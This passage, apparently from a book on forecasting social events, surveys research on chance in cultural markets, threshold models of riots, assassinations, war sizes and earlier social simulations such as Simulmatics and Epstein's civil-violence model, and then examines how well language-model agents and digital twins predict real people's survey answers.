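Researchers can rerun some small social events to see whether the outcome repeats, though they can't do this for the opening of the Berlin Wall in 1989. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a music website called Music Lab and ran the same competition between songs many times.

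They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it. The program randomly assigned them to two groups. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The other also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song, and the program divided this group among eight separate "worlds". Every song started with zero downloads in each world, and participants saw only the counts from their own.

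In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in an order shuffled for each person. In the second, they appeared in a single column, with the most popular song at the top for participants who could see the download counts. This made other people's choices much harder to overlook.

The experiments measured a song's quality by its downloads among people who chose alone. In all eight worlds of both experiments, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among those people. Different songs became hits in different worlds. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the people who chose alone, and the gap was wider in the second experiment. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

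To someone looking at a single world, its listeners would have seemed to agree on what was good, and to agree more as they saw more of each other's choices. Researchers could tell how much of that agreement was luck only by comparing that world with the other seven. Nobody can make this comparison for real events, because history happens only once.

Salganik and colleagues point out that their song-download website lacked advertising, critics and conversation, and they suspect that social influence is far stronger in real markets. It could be stronger still in a revolution, because facing the police alone is much riskier than downloading a free song, though an experiment on songs can't establish that.

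Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, then ran a music market with 12,207 participants and showed some of them a reversed popularity ranking. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, which suggests that a strong enough underlying preference can survive a bad start.

### What better data would fix

A forecast of a strike or an uprising can fail because nobody knows the thresholds. Even a forecaster who knows them perfectly can be wrong, because who is present and who acts first still depend on chance, and this problem needs a different remedy.

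Granovetter's crowd shows how chance can produce different outcomes in two identical cities, or in one city on two evenings. Suppose that exactly 1 per cent of people in a large city have each threshold from 0 to 99, that the forecaster knows this, and that 100 people gather at random. There is a 37 per cent chance that nobody has a threshold of 0 and nothing happens. There is a further 14 per cent chance that exactly one person has a threshold of 0 but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot stops at one person. More than half of all such crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly.

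This forecaster can't say what will happen tonight, but he can give a sound probability. A simulation that drew thousands of crowds from the right population would produce the same probability, and its forecasts would be well calibrated over many evenings.

If the thresholds are wrong, more runs don't help. Suppose 2 per cent of people in the city have a threshold of 0, but the modeller assumes 1 per cent. The true chance that nobody starts a riot is 13 per cent, but the model's estimate is 37 per cent. An error of one percentage point, in a group that most surveys would barely pick up, makes the estimate nearly three times too high. This matters for language-model agents because they tend to vary less than the people they stand for.

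The line between missing data and chance depends on how much anyone could know. Salganik and colleagues write that nobody could remove the unpredictability in their experiment by learning more about the songs or the participants. That is true of knowledge about the participants as a group. Someone who also knew the order in which they would arrive, and how each would react to every possible download count, could in principle have worked out the winners, but nobody knows these things beforehand. A simulated population at best resembles the city statistically, so its builders can at most know the odds of each outcome in the square.

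### Leaders who live and leaders who die

The person who decides an event may also be famous. Historians have long disagreed about how much particular leaders matter. Comparing a country before and after a change of leader doesn't settle the question, because leaders often lose power when a country is already changing.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) avoided this problem by comparing successful and failed assassination attempts. On 8 November 1939 a bomb went off in a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes after Hitler had left. Since luck largely determines whether such an attempt succeeds, the countries where leaders died should on average resemble those where leaders survived. Any later difference between the two groups is then probably an effect of the leaders' deaths.

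Jones and Olken's data cover attempts on world leaders from 1875 to 2004. *Kill Joy*, in the American magazine Reason, puts the sample at 298 attempts and 59 deaths. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat was assassinated than in the year after a failed attempt, and on average the change lasted. Assassinations of democratic leaders had little effect, according to History News Network's *Harvard economist says assassinations have little effect in democracies*. Jones and Olken also found that assassinations changed the intensity of small wars.

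This is some of the best evidence that individuals can alter a country's course, since it doesn't depend on interpreting any one leader's life. But it comes from only 59 deaths, not all of them autocrats. It also compares deaths with narrow escapes, and a dictator who survives a bomb may respond with arrests. If so, part of the 13 points would come from failed attempts making things worse.

The figure is of limited use to a forecaster, partly because usually nobody knows that an attempt is coming. Also, only about one attempt in five killed its target. If that rate holds for autocrats, someone who knew that an attempt was coming, but not how it would end, should put the probability of a move towards democracy less than three percentage points above the rate that follows failed attempts.

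### Wars and heavy tails

Averages can also mislead about how much damage an event will do. The sizes of wars have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that extreme wars are rare but still common and large enough to make up most of the total damage. Human height isn't distributed this way, so the tallest person in a thousand adds almost nothing to the group's total height.

In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths, he found that the chance of a war killing more than *x* people is proportional to *x* to the power −0.53. The chance of exceeding a death toll ten times as high is therefore about 0.3 times as large. Because deaths increase faster than frequency falls, the largest wars contribute the most to the total death toll.

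A simplified version, with five sizes of war and the same ratio throughout, makes the effect visible.

| Deaths per war | Wars out of 1,000 | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.7 million |
| 10,000 | 210 | 2.1 million |
| 100,000 | 63 | 6.3 million |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 19 million |
| 10,000,000 | 8 | 80 million |

Eight wars out of 1,000 cause about three quarters of the deaths. The average is about 108,000 deaths per war, which does not describe any of the five sizes well.

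The average of past wars is a poor guide for the same reason. A record of 95 wars from this imaginary world would have a 47 per cent chance of including none of the largest kind. The average in a record without them would be around 28,000, about a quarter of the true average, and a historian could not tell from the data that anything was missing. A modeller who ran a simulation 95 times would have the same problem, even if the simulation were perfect.

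Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb addressed this problem in *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), which covers about 2,000 years of armed conflict. They estimated the shape of the tail, capping deaths at the world's population, and used it to calculate the average death toll. Their estimate was considerably larger than the average of the recorded conflicts.

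There has been no war between great powers on the scale of the two world wars since 1945. Clauset also calculated that this pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statistics alone could distinguish it from chance. The world may well have become more peaceful, for instance because of nuclear weapons or trade, but the argument for this has to rest on such causes because the record of wars is too short to prove it.

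### Conditions and sparks

Many scholars of revolution would object to this focus on thresholds and assassins. In their view, revolutions come from lasting conditions such as poverty, a bankrupt state or a divided elite, and if one trigger fails, another will follow. Turchin's forecast, which combines slow pressures with unpredictable triggers, belongs to this tradition.

The events of 1989 give the objection a good deal of support. Communist governments fell in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania within about a year. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of falling that year, the chance of all six falling would have been less than one in ten billion. The collapses must have had a common cause or set each other off. *Excerpt from Behind the Berlin Wall* (Major, 2014) points to structural problems that the countries shared.

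Forecasts based on social conditions alone would predict too many revolutions. In an interview with Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, Kuran points out that many countries had the same inequality and religious repression as the Shah's Iran but no revolution. He accepts that these conditions are necessary, since without them there would be no hidden opposition to come into the open. But nobody can know which event will set off a revolution. In December 2010 Mohamed Bouazizi, a Tunisian street vendor, set himself on fire, and the protests that followed toppled the government. According to Kuran, dozens of people had done the same before him without starting anything, but this time somebody filmed it.

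American riots in the 1960s show how both conditions and chance can affect whether a riot occurs. The sociologist Seymour Spilerman looked for features of cities that explained the number and severity of racial disorders between 1961 and 1968. Only the size of the Black population and, to a much lesser extent, whether the city was in the South made an important difference. Granovetter suggested that a larger population produces more incidents that could, by chance, grow into riots. If any street incident has a 10 per cent chance of growing into a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90 per cent chance of escaping a riot, while a city with ten incidents has only a 35 per cent chance.

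On this account, a forecaster with good data on conditions could predict roughly how many cities will have riots over several years, but would do badly at predicting which city or which week. Beissinger (2023), in *The Evolving Study of Revolution*, calls for research that connects these conditions with the course of protests, after a period when most research focused on the protests.

How much an individual matters seems to depend on how soon somebody else would have done the same thing. On the night of 9 November 1989, Harald Jäger, an East German border guard, ignored his orders and opened a gate in the Berlin Wall to a huge crowd. His choice decided what happened that night, but 300,000 people had already marched in Leipzig, and another guard would probably have opened a gate before long if he hadn't.

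Mikhail Gorbachev is a harder case, because one condition the six countries shared was his policy of keeping Soviet tanks in their barracks. Earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and a different leader might have done so again.

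## The forecasting record of earlier social models

Researchers have simulated societies on computers since about 1960, and some of their models produced figures that anyone could later compare with events. Published forecasts like these are easier to judge than how much Gorbachev mattered in 1989, which historians may never settle because nobody can rerun that year under a different Soviet leader.

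### Voters in 480 types

Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive and lifelong Democrat, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in New York in 1959. On election night in 1952, he had watched a computer on television forecast Eisenhower's victory, and he wanted a similar machine for the Democrats. The founders believed they could predict how people would vote, what they would buy and when they might riot, according to *History Does Not Compute*, Kramer's review of the historian Jill Lepore's book about them.

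The best-documented forecast from these earlier social models concerned the 1960 election, in which John F. Kennedy, a Catholic, stood against Richard Nixon. Janda's 1967 survey, *Computer applications in political science*, explains how it worked. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his team took about fifty national opinion surveys from 1952 to 1958 and sorted the respondents by seven characteristics into 480 types, such as lower-income Protestant women in the rural Midwest. Late in the summer of 1960, the team simulated what would happen if Kennedy confronted the religious issue directly. The program applied a rule to each type for how religion would change its vote, without simulating any conversation between voters. For example, if 60 per cent of a Protestant type usually voted Democratic and the team assumed that one in ten of those would desert a Catholic, Kennedy would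 get 54 per cent of that type.

The results had a correlation of 0.82 with Kennedy's actual vote, which is impressive for a simulation whose newest data were two years old. The correlation shows that Pool's team knew roughly where Kennedy would do well, but not whether they could have predicted the winner. It measures only whether the estimates rise and fall with the real figures, so it would still have been 0.82 if every estimate had been five points too high. An error of that size would have been far larger than Kennedy's margin in the popular vote, which was less than 0.2 points.

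The company advised Kennedy to condemn anti-Catholic prejudice openly, and he did. But The New Republic's *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction* reports that his close advisers already thought much the same. Newspapers later overstated the computer's effect on the election by calling it Kennedy's secret weapon, according to the Computer History Museum's *IF/THEN*.

Simulmatics then took on harder problems. The Pentagon hired it to study opinion in Vietnam, but closed the project in 1967 after it had produced little usable research. Officials also had the company try to predict riots in Rochester, New York, and it issued "an unqualified prediction of violence to occur about 11 P.M." on Sunday 23 July 1967. The New Republic reports that nobody is sure whether the riot took place. The company insisted that it had, and that the police had defused it. If a forecaster can credit the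 police whenever a night is quiet, its predictions can hardly ever be proved wrong. The deadliest American riot of that year began the same day in Detroit. Simulmatics went bankrupt in 1970.

In the 1960s, two doctoral students, Michael Shapiro and Cleo Cherryholmes, built a simulation of the US House of Representatives in which agents influenced one another. The program first estimated from each member's background how he or she was likely to vote on a bill. Members without a strong leaning then had simulated conversations with colleagues, chosen at random but with higher odds for people from the same party, region or committee. Janda reports that the program got 85 per cent of individual votes right and that its totals on about 50 bills had a correlation above 0.95 with the real ones. Those votes had already taken place, though, and without a comparison to a simple rule that everybody votes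 with their party, we can't tell how much the simulated conversations added.

### A stability index for every country

In an essay that the CIA dates to 1962, Orrin Clotworthy, one of its officers, wanted to forecast elections without polling voters. He argued that every vote has a cause, and that a computer might find measurable quantities that track those causes. For the next president of Guatemala, his examples were the coffee crop, bullfight attendance and refrigerator sales, though he conceded that these might have nothing to do with the result. American intelligence officers often worked on police states where they couldn't run an honest poll, so they had reason to want a method that didn't need one.

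Clotworthy's *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers* compares people to gas molecules, as Asimov did, and says that forecasts of their collective behavior might have to stay secret. For example, if the CIA discovered that Tito, the Yugoslav leader, became less popular whenever Yugoslavs drank more plum brandy, it would have to keep this from Tito, because he would doctor the figures if he found out.

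He made two predictions that we can check. He wouldn't bet against a computer that could simulate an individual leader, such as Mao Zedong, by the year 2000. No such computer existed by then, and Aaru's failure with Trump and Powell suggests that the problem is still hard. He also proposed a "stability index" for perhaps 1975. Each country would start with a score, every intelligence report would raise or lower it, and the computer would print a daily map of political conditions around the world. This prediction was early but broadly right. In 1994 the CIA began funding a statistical project on political instability, and the project's results are among the best in this field.

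Computers changed American politics in the meantime, but mostly through databases and direct mail, according to the short summary published with *SimPolitics* (McKelvey, 2026), a history of attempts to model voters and the world.

### Models that explain a pattern

Social scientists who built rule-based agent-based models often did not aim to forecast anything. The economist Thomas Schelling published the classic example in 1971. In his model, black and white counters on a chessboard represent households, and some squares are empty. A household moves to an empty square if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours share its colour. Each move changes the neighbourhood the household leaves and the one it joins, so other households may then want to move too. When every household is content, the board has large blocks of one colour, and 70 per cent of a typical household's neighbours may share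 its colour, although it required only a third.

Schelling's chessboard model shows that mild preferences about neighbors can produce segregation. But it doesn't represent actual dates or a particular city, and cities can also become segregated in other ways. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reports the criticism that the model leaves out structural racism and redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in Black districts. Because mild preferences and redlining leave similar patterns on the map, a mayor could learn little from the model about whether banning redlining would help.

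Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell went further in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. In their Sugarscape model, agents wander over a landscape where sugar grows back after they eat it. The agents differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn. Each agent's rule is to look around, go to the free square with the most sugar, and collect it. After a while, a few agents hold a lot of sugar and most hold little, a distribution much like that of wealth in real economies.

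Epstein and Axtell considered a social pattern explained once a set of individual rules was shown to generate it. This is a weak test, because infinitely many rules can generate the same pattern. Chesney, Jaffer and Pasley (2024), in *Examining inverse generative social science to study targets of interest*, illustrate this with a loaded die thrown against a slope that cancels the loading, so each side comes up about one time in six. A model that assumed a fair die would match these throws but fail once someone threw the die on a level table. Rare pivotal events often involve a similar change in conditions, so a model that matches past patterns may not forecast them.

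### Epstein's formula for rebellion

In 2002 Epstein published a model of riots and rebellions, *Modeling civil violence*, which is the closest that this tradition came to the subject of revolution. Citizens and police officers move about on a grid. Each citizen has a level of hardship between 0 and 1, and the government has a legitimacy between 0 and 1. Then

grievance = hardship × (1 − legitimacy)

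Citizens also consider the danger. Each one counts the police officers, *C*, and the active rebels, *A*, within sight, including himself or herself among the rebels. Ormazábal, Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram in a one-dimensional civil disorder model*, give the estimated chance of arrest as

*P* = 1 − e^(−2.3 × *C* / *A*)

The constant 2.3 makes this chance 90 per cent when one officer faces one rebel. Multiplying *P* by the citizen's aversion to risk gives the net risk, and the citizen rebels if

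grievance − net risk > *T*

where *T* is a fixed threshold, the same for everybody. Officers arrest rebels they can see, one at a time, and each prisoner serves a random term.

If the crane operator from the port has a hardship of 0.9 after the lost pay and the government's legitimacy is 0.6, her grievance is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. In this example, her risk aversion is 0.5, *T* is 0.1, and one officer is in sight.

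| Others already rebelling | Chance of arrest | Net risk | Grievance − net risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.09 | stays quiet |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.02 | stays quiet |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | stays quiet |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.14 | rebels |

With one police officer present, an agent in Epstein's model might join a rebellion once three others have. If a second officer arrives, she waits for six. Epstein's formula therefore amounts to a threshold like those in Granovetter's crowd, except that it rises with the number of police.

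In the simulation, long quiet periods alternate with sudden bursts of rebellion, which looks much like real unrest. Thron and Jackson (2015), in *Practicality of Agent-Based Modeling of Civil Violence*, found that the bursts depend on a detail of the program. Uri Wilensky, who wrote the most widely used version, rounds *C* / *A* down to a whole number, and he observed that bursts occur only with the rounding. When one officer faces two rebels, rounding changes the ratio from a half to zero, so the crane operator sees no danger and joins after just one other person has. Epstein's paper also reports bursts, so his program presumably had a similar step.

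Thron and Jackson then ran the model with 4,480 citizens and 152 officers, replacing the rounding with a smooth curve that still rose steeply at a certain crowd size. The program scattered officers at random, and outbursts began wherever police happened to be absent. Real police forces don't deploy at random, and real riots tend to start with an outrage, such as the fatal police shooting of Mark Duggan in London in 2011. Paradoxically, doubling the share of extremists in the model made outbursts about 5 per cent rarer, probably because its extremists protest even when alone and so spend nearly all their time in jail.

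The main problem for a forecaster is that nobody can measure the inputs. Epstein supported the grievance formula with a plausibility argument, and Thron and Jackson know of no empirical study that has confirmed it or shown which survey questions would measure hardship or *T*. Small errors would greatly change the forecast. As the share of citizens who would ever rebel rose from 60 to 90 per cent, large outbursts became nearly a thousand times as frequent, so an error of ten percentage points in that share changes the forecast tenfold on average.

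Thron and Jackson suggest getting round this by adjusting the inputs until the model's riots match the number and sizes of the region's past riots. That would work, but the model would then be reproducing a base rate that the modeller had put in. They conclude that the model is better for understanding riots in general than for predicting them, and they expect the same to be true of any mathematical model of riots. Such a model may identify places at high risk, but some of those will stay quiet for years while a serious riot breaks out somewhere it rated as safe.

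### A valley and an economy

Researchers have tested some agent-based models against real data. In 2002 Axtell, Epstein and several archaeologists published a simulation of Long House Valley in Arizona, where ancestral Pueblo people, usually called the Anasazi at the time of publication, grew maize until about 1300. Each agent was a household that moved, split or died out according to how much it could grow. The researchers reconstructed each year's harvest from tree rings and soils. The simulated population rose and fell much as the archaeological record suggests the real one did.

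Marco Janssen rebuilt the model for *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (2009) and found that most of the fit came from two settings that adjust how many people the valley could feed. Simulating the households' decisions fit the data only modestly better than assuming that the population always equalled that maximum. The simulation also failed to reproduce the most dramatic event in the valley's history, when everybody left around 1300. In the model, the land could still have supported a smaller population. The original researchers suspected that people left for social reasons, which the model did not include.

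*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), by Sebastian Poledna and three colleagues, reports the method's strongest success. They modelled Austria's economy in great detail, using national accounts, census data and tables of what each industry buys from the others. Firms in the model forecast growth and inflation by extrapolating from recent figures. The team compared the model's forecasts with those of two standard kinds of model, a statistical one that projects past relationships forward and one used by many central banks, in which households and firms plan ahead. The agent-based model was competitive with both in forecasting economic growth, inflation, household consumption and investment.

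All four are national totals or averages that statisticians publish every quarter, so Poledna's team had plenty of data to fit the model and many outcomes to check it against. Because the comparison covers years after the 2008 financial crisis, it supports using such models for ordinary quarters but doesn't show whether this one would have given any warning of the crash.

### Which countries will break down

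Researchers in the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA began funding in 1994 under another name, look for measurements that distinguished countries shortly before a breakdown from countries that stayed stable. They don't simulate people. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone (whose theory Turchin used) and his colleagues studied civil wars, the collapse of democratic government and similar crises from 1955 to 2003. They compared each country approaching a crisis with three stable ones.

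Four measurements were enough to tell the two groups apart two years ahead with over 80 per cent accuracy: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. The type of government mattered most, and partial democracies split into hostile factions were at the highest risk.

With 80 per cent accuracy, most of the model's warnings would be false alarms, because in the real world far more than three countries stay stable for each one that breaks down. If 3 of 160 countries will have a crisis, and the model correctly classifies 80 per cent of both the unstable and the stable countries, it flags on average 2.4 of the three and about 31 of the other 157. A flagged country then has a 7 per cent chance of a crisis, compared with 2 per cent for countries in general and 0.5 per cent for those without a flag.

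I would still call this a good forecast for insurance, and a foreign ministry should likewise treat it as a reason to watch some thirty countries more closely. The probability may be sound, but the forecast can't identify which two or three of those countries will break down, and it doesn't model individuals such as a street vendor or a border guard.

The ViEWS project at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo has published forecasts of political violence every month since 2018. The forecasts reach up to three years ahead and cover whole countries and squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Because they appear before the events, anyone can check them against what happened.

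Conflict forecasts look most accurate when nothing changes, which is when they are least needed. Suppose 30 of 200 countries are at war in January, and by February one of those wars has ended and a new one has begun in another country. A forecast that February will be like January is right about 198 countries but misses the only new war. A high overall score may therefore show little more than that wars tend to continue.

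Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call the outbreak of violence in a previously peaceful country the hard problem of conflict prediction. In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), they used the topics of more than four million newspaper articles in a statistical model. News helps because it can change before violence starts. Past violence is the best predictor elsewhere, but these countries have no record of it. Even with news data, new wars are much harder to predict than continuing ones, and a forecaster who wants to catch most new wars has to accept many false alarms.

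The ViEWS team also ran a competition to forecast changes in the level of fighting in Africa between October 2020 and March 2021. Paola Vesco and colleagues report in *United They Stand* (2022) that a combination of all the entries did better than the average entry. War broke out in the Ethiopian region of Tigray in November 2020, which the simplest benchmark, a forecast of no change, could not have predicted.

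### Experts against simple rules

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Igor Grossmann and colleagues tested whether social scientists can see changes that formulas miss. In the first of two tournaments, 86 teams received past data on American society and forecast the next twelve months of measures including life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial bias and the mood of social media posts. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts in the second tournament, using newer data.

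On average the scientists did no better than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that next month will equal this month or the historical average, and no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simple models and relied on past data. The tournaments began in the first months of the pandemic, an unusually hard time to forecast. But they tested the most modest of the four abilities, matching an average, and a simulation should be able to beat the "same as last month" rule at this before anyone claims it can foresee a revolution.

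### What language models change

Agent-based modelling grew quickly in the 1990s and stalled after 2010. Larooij and Törnberg attribute the stall to problems with validation. Modellers often chose their agents' rules because they seemed sensible, with little supporting data. Once social scientists had plenty of digital data, journals began to ask for proof that a model matched the real world, and many modellers couldn't provide it. Researchers who tried to reproduce published models almost never succeeded, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs.

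Language models have revived the field, and Larooij and Törnberg conducted a systematic review of the new studies to see whether they had solved the old problem of validation. They recorded what each study simulated and how its builders validated it, then asked whether the validation suited the model's stated purpose. A study that aims to explain how rumours spread, for instance, needs evidence about how they spread, and natural-sounding messages from the agents aren't enough. The review found that researchers increasingly acknowledge the need for validation but often rely on whether the output looks plausible, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism they want to study.

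They argue that language models may make validation harder. The models are opaque, as Taillandier and colleagues described, and can turn a persona into an exaggerated stereotype of its group. Their training text also includes the scientific literature. If simulated households sort themselves into separate districts, the modeller may have rediscovered Schelling's result, or the base model may be repeating descriptions of his work. Language models can also behave erratically in situations unlike anything in their training text, which is a serious weakness for studying rare events.

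A good reply to part of this is that the old models were full of arbitrary rules, and a language model removes the need for some of them. In Epstein's model, citizens could react only to police and rebels, and he had to define grievance as hardship times (one minus legitimacy), a formula that a language-model agent doesn't need. Larooij and Törnberg concede that the complaint that the old agents were too simple to represent people seems not to apply to the new ones.

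Faults are harder to trace in a population of language-model agents than in the earlier models. Thron and Jackson could find the rounding step behind Epstein's bursts because it was a single line in a program. If the language-model agents riot too easily, the best available check is to ask them and the people they are meant to represent the same questions.

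## How well agents match individual people

Since about 2023, researchers have asked language-model agents and real people the same questions and compared their answers. The agents did well in the first comparisons. Later studies with stricter scoring found that the agents predicted fairly well how people in general answer a question, but predicted little of how individuals differ.

### Silicon samples and interviews

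In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the social backgrounds of thousands of real survey respondents and had it answer as each of them. They called the result a silicon sample. The simulated answers reproduced many of the links between background, attitudes and voting found in the human survey, according to *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of the field.

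A person's social background gives a model little information about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) collected more. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The researchers then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer as that person. The participants themselves filled in the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test and played games for real money.

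The first version of the study reported a score of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey. This score is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency, so the agents gave the right answer less than 85 per cent of the time. When participants answered the survey again two weeks later, they repeated only about 80 per cent of their answers, because people waver between "agree" and "strongly agree" or change their minds. If someone repeats 80 answers out of 100 and the agent matches 68 of the 100, the agent scores 68/80, or 85 per cent.

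In November 2026 Park's team reran the study with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Source of the answers | Same answer as the person | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, every time | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
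| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

A rule that gives everybody the most common answer scores 75 per cent on the relative scale, so a score of 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between that rule's score and the person's own consistency each agent closes. The best-informed agents close two thirds of the gap, which is a real achievement. Agents given only demographic facts close about a twentieth. This is a problem for very large simulations, because their builders rarely have more than demographic facts for most of the population.

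The interviews don't need to be long. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Simile's three founders are among the researchers, though the team designed the study and collected its data before the company existed.

### Predicting experiments

Social scientists are often less interested in any one person than in differences between groups, such as whether people blame someone more for harm that looks deliberate. Park's team cites a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues as evidence that language models can sometimes predict the results of experiments they haven't seen.

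The team also chose five published experiments and ran them on both its participants and their agents. Experiments with larger effects among the participants tended to have larger effects among the agents too, with a correlation of 0.92 for the best-informed agents. Five experiments are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, and the usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.99.

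The agents exaggerated effect sizes, which researchers often express as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The median exaggeration was a factor of 4.9 for the best-informed agents and 8.2 for agents with demographic facts. This is partly because the agents differ too little from one another, which makes the standard deviation too small. If two groups differ by one point on a scale and the standard deviation is two points, the effect is 0.5. If the standard deviation is only one point, the same difference gives an effect of 1.

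One of the five experiments was about people's willingness to harm others they had come to see as less than human. The real participants showed practically no effect (0.04), but agents given demographic facts showed a statistically significant effect of 0.23. A researcher who relied on these agents would have reported a cause of violence that the human data did not support.

In a 2025 position paper, Anthis and colleagues called simulations a promising research method. Wu and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that simulations could remove many of the practical obstacles to collecting data if researchers deal with problems such as bias and a lack of diversity. Park's team paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys, while an agent can answer a thousand drafts of a questionnaire without fatigue. Researchers can also put agents in situations that would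 be unethical to impose on a person.

This is a good case for using agents in pilot studies. If the agents mislead a researcher about the wording of a question, the real survey will probably reveal the mistake a month later, but someone forecasting an uprising has no follow-up survey to catch the agents' errors.

### Telling people apart

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides data for building digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans, using each person's answers to over 500 questions. In first tests, the twins predicted participants' answers 88 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced them when asked again.

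*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) reports a harder test by several of the same researchers and colleagues from across the social sciences. They invited the participants back for 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance. The 1,784 people who took part and their twins answered the same questions.

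| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is one minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. Random answers score 0.63. Giving twins hundreds of the person's survey answers in addition to 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, too little to distinguish from chance.

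For each outcome, Peng and colleagues measured the correlation between people's answers and those of their twins, which shows whether people who answered higher than others had twins that did so too. A correlation of 0.20 is clearly better than demographic facts alone achieve, but it means that the twins account for only about 4 per cent of the variance in people's answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, using the twins to guess which of two randomly chosen people will give the higher answer would produce the right guess about 56 per cent of the time.

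The first interview study had reported much higher correlations because it calculated them within each person instead of between people. In the 2026 rerun, the interview agents' personality scores have a correlation of 0.83 with the real ones when calculated across each person's five traits. Most people rate themselves as more conscientious than neurotic, so an agent can raise this correlation by reproducing that common pattern. When calculated across people for each trait separately, the correlation is 0.56. A forecaster who wants to know which dockworkers will walk out first needs this between-person correlation.

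*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examines how much of the agents' apparent success comes from knowing the typical answer. In four data sets, it compares agents with a rule that ignores the person and predicts the average of other people's answers to the same question.

| Data set | Agents' accuracy | Accuracy of the average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Peng's new studies | 75.8 | 76.9 |
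| Toubia's original tests | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| Argyle's election surveys | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| 40 experiments new to the model | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The agents did worse than simply guessing the average human answer in all four comparisons. However, that guess requires real people's answers to the question, while the agents can do without them, an advantage the table doesn't show. For a question nobody has asked before, the agents' average may be the only estimate available. In Peng's studies, questions with high human averages also tended to get high averages from the twins, but the twins' average was typically off by about a third of a standard deviation. Averaging the answers of ten people chosen at random would give about the same error.

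Ahn and colleagues then subtracted the average answer to each question, so that only the differences between people remained. The agents explained 4.4 per cent of these differences in Peng's studies, 5.3 in Toubia's tests, 10.8 in the election surveys and 1.8 in the new experiments. No method could explain all of them, because people's answers change from one survey to the next. In Toubia's data the stable part, and so the ceiling for any predictor, was 61 per cent. (An earlier version of the paper used somewhat different data and settings and put the figures at about 3 per cent for Peng's studies and 54 per cent for the ceiling.)

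The personas carried some information about individuals. When Ahn's team shuffled the twins' answers 10,000 times so that each person got somebody else's twin, no shuffle scored close to the correct pairing. But most of that information was about general tendencies, such as the crane operator at the port giving slightly higher answers than her colleagues to every question. Such tendencies make up only 6 per cent of the differences between people in Toubia's data. Particular views on particular questions, such as an unusual bitterness about this employer, make up 55 per cent, and change between one occasion and the next makes up 39 per cent. The twins recovered about a tenth of the part that comes from particular views, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. Asking the crane operator once about strikes would probably be more informative than asking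 her 500 questions about other things.

### When an interview helps

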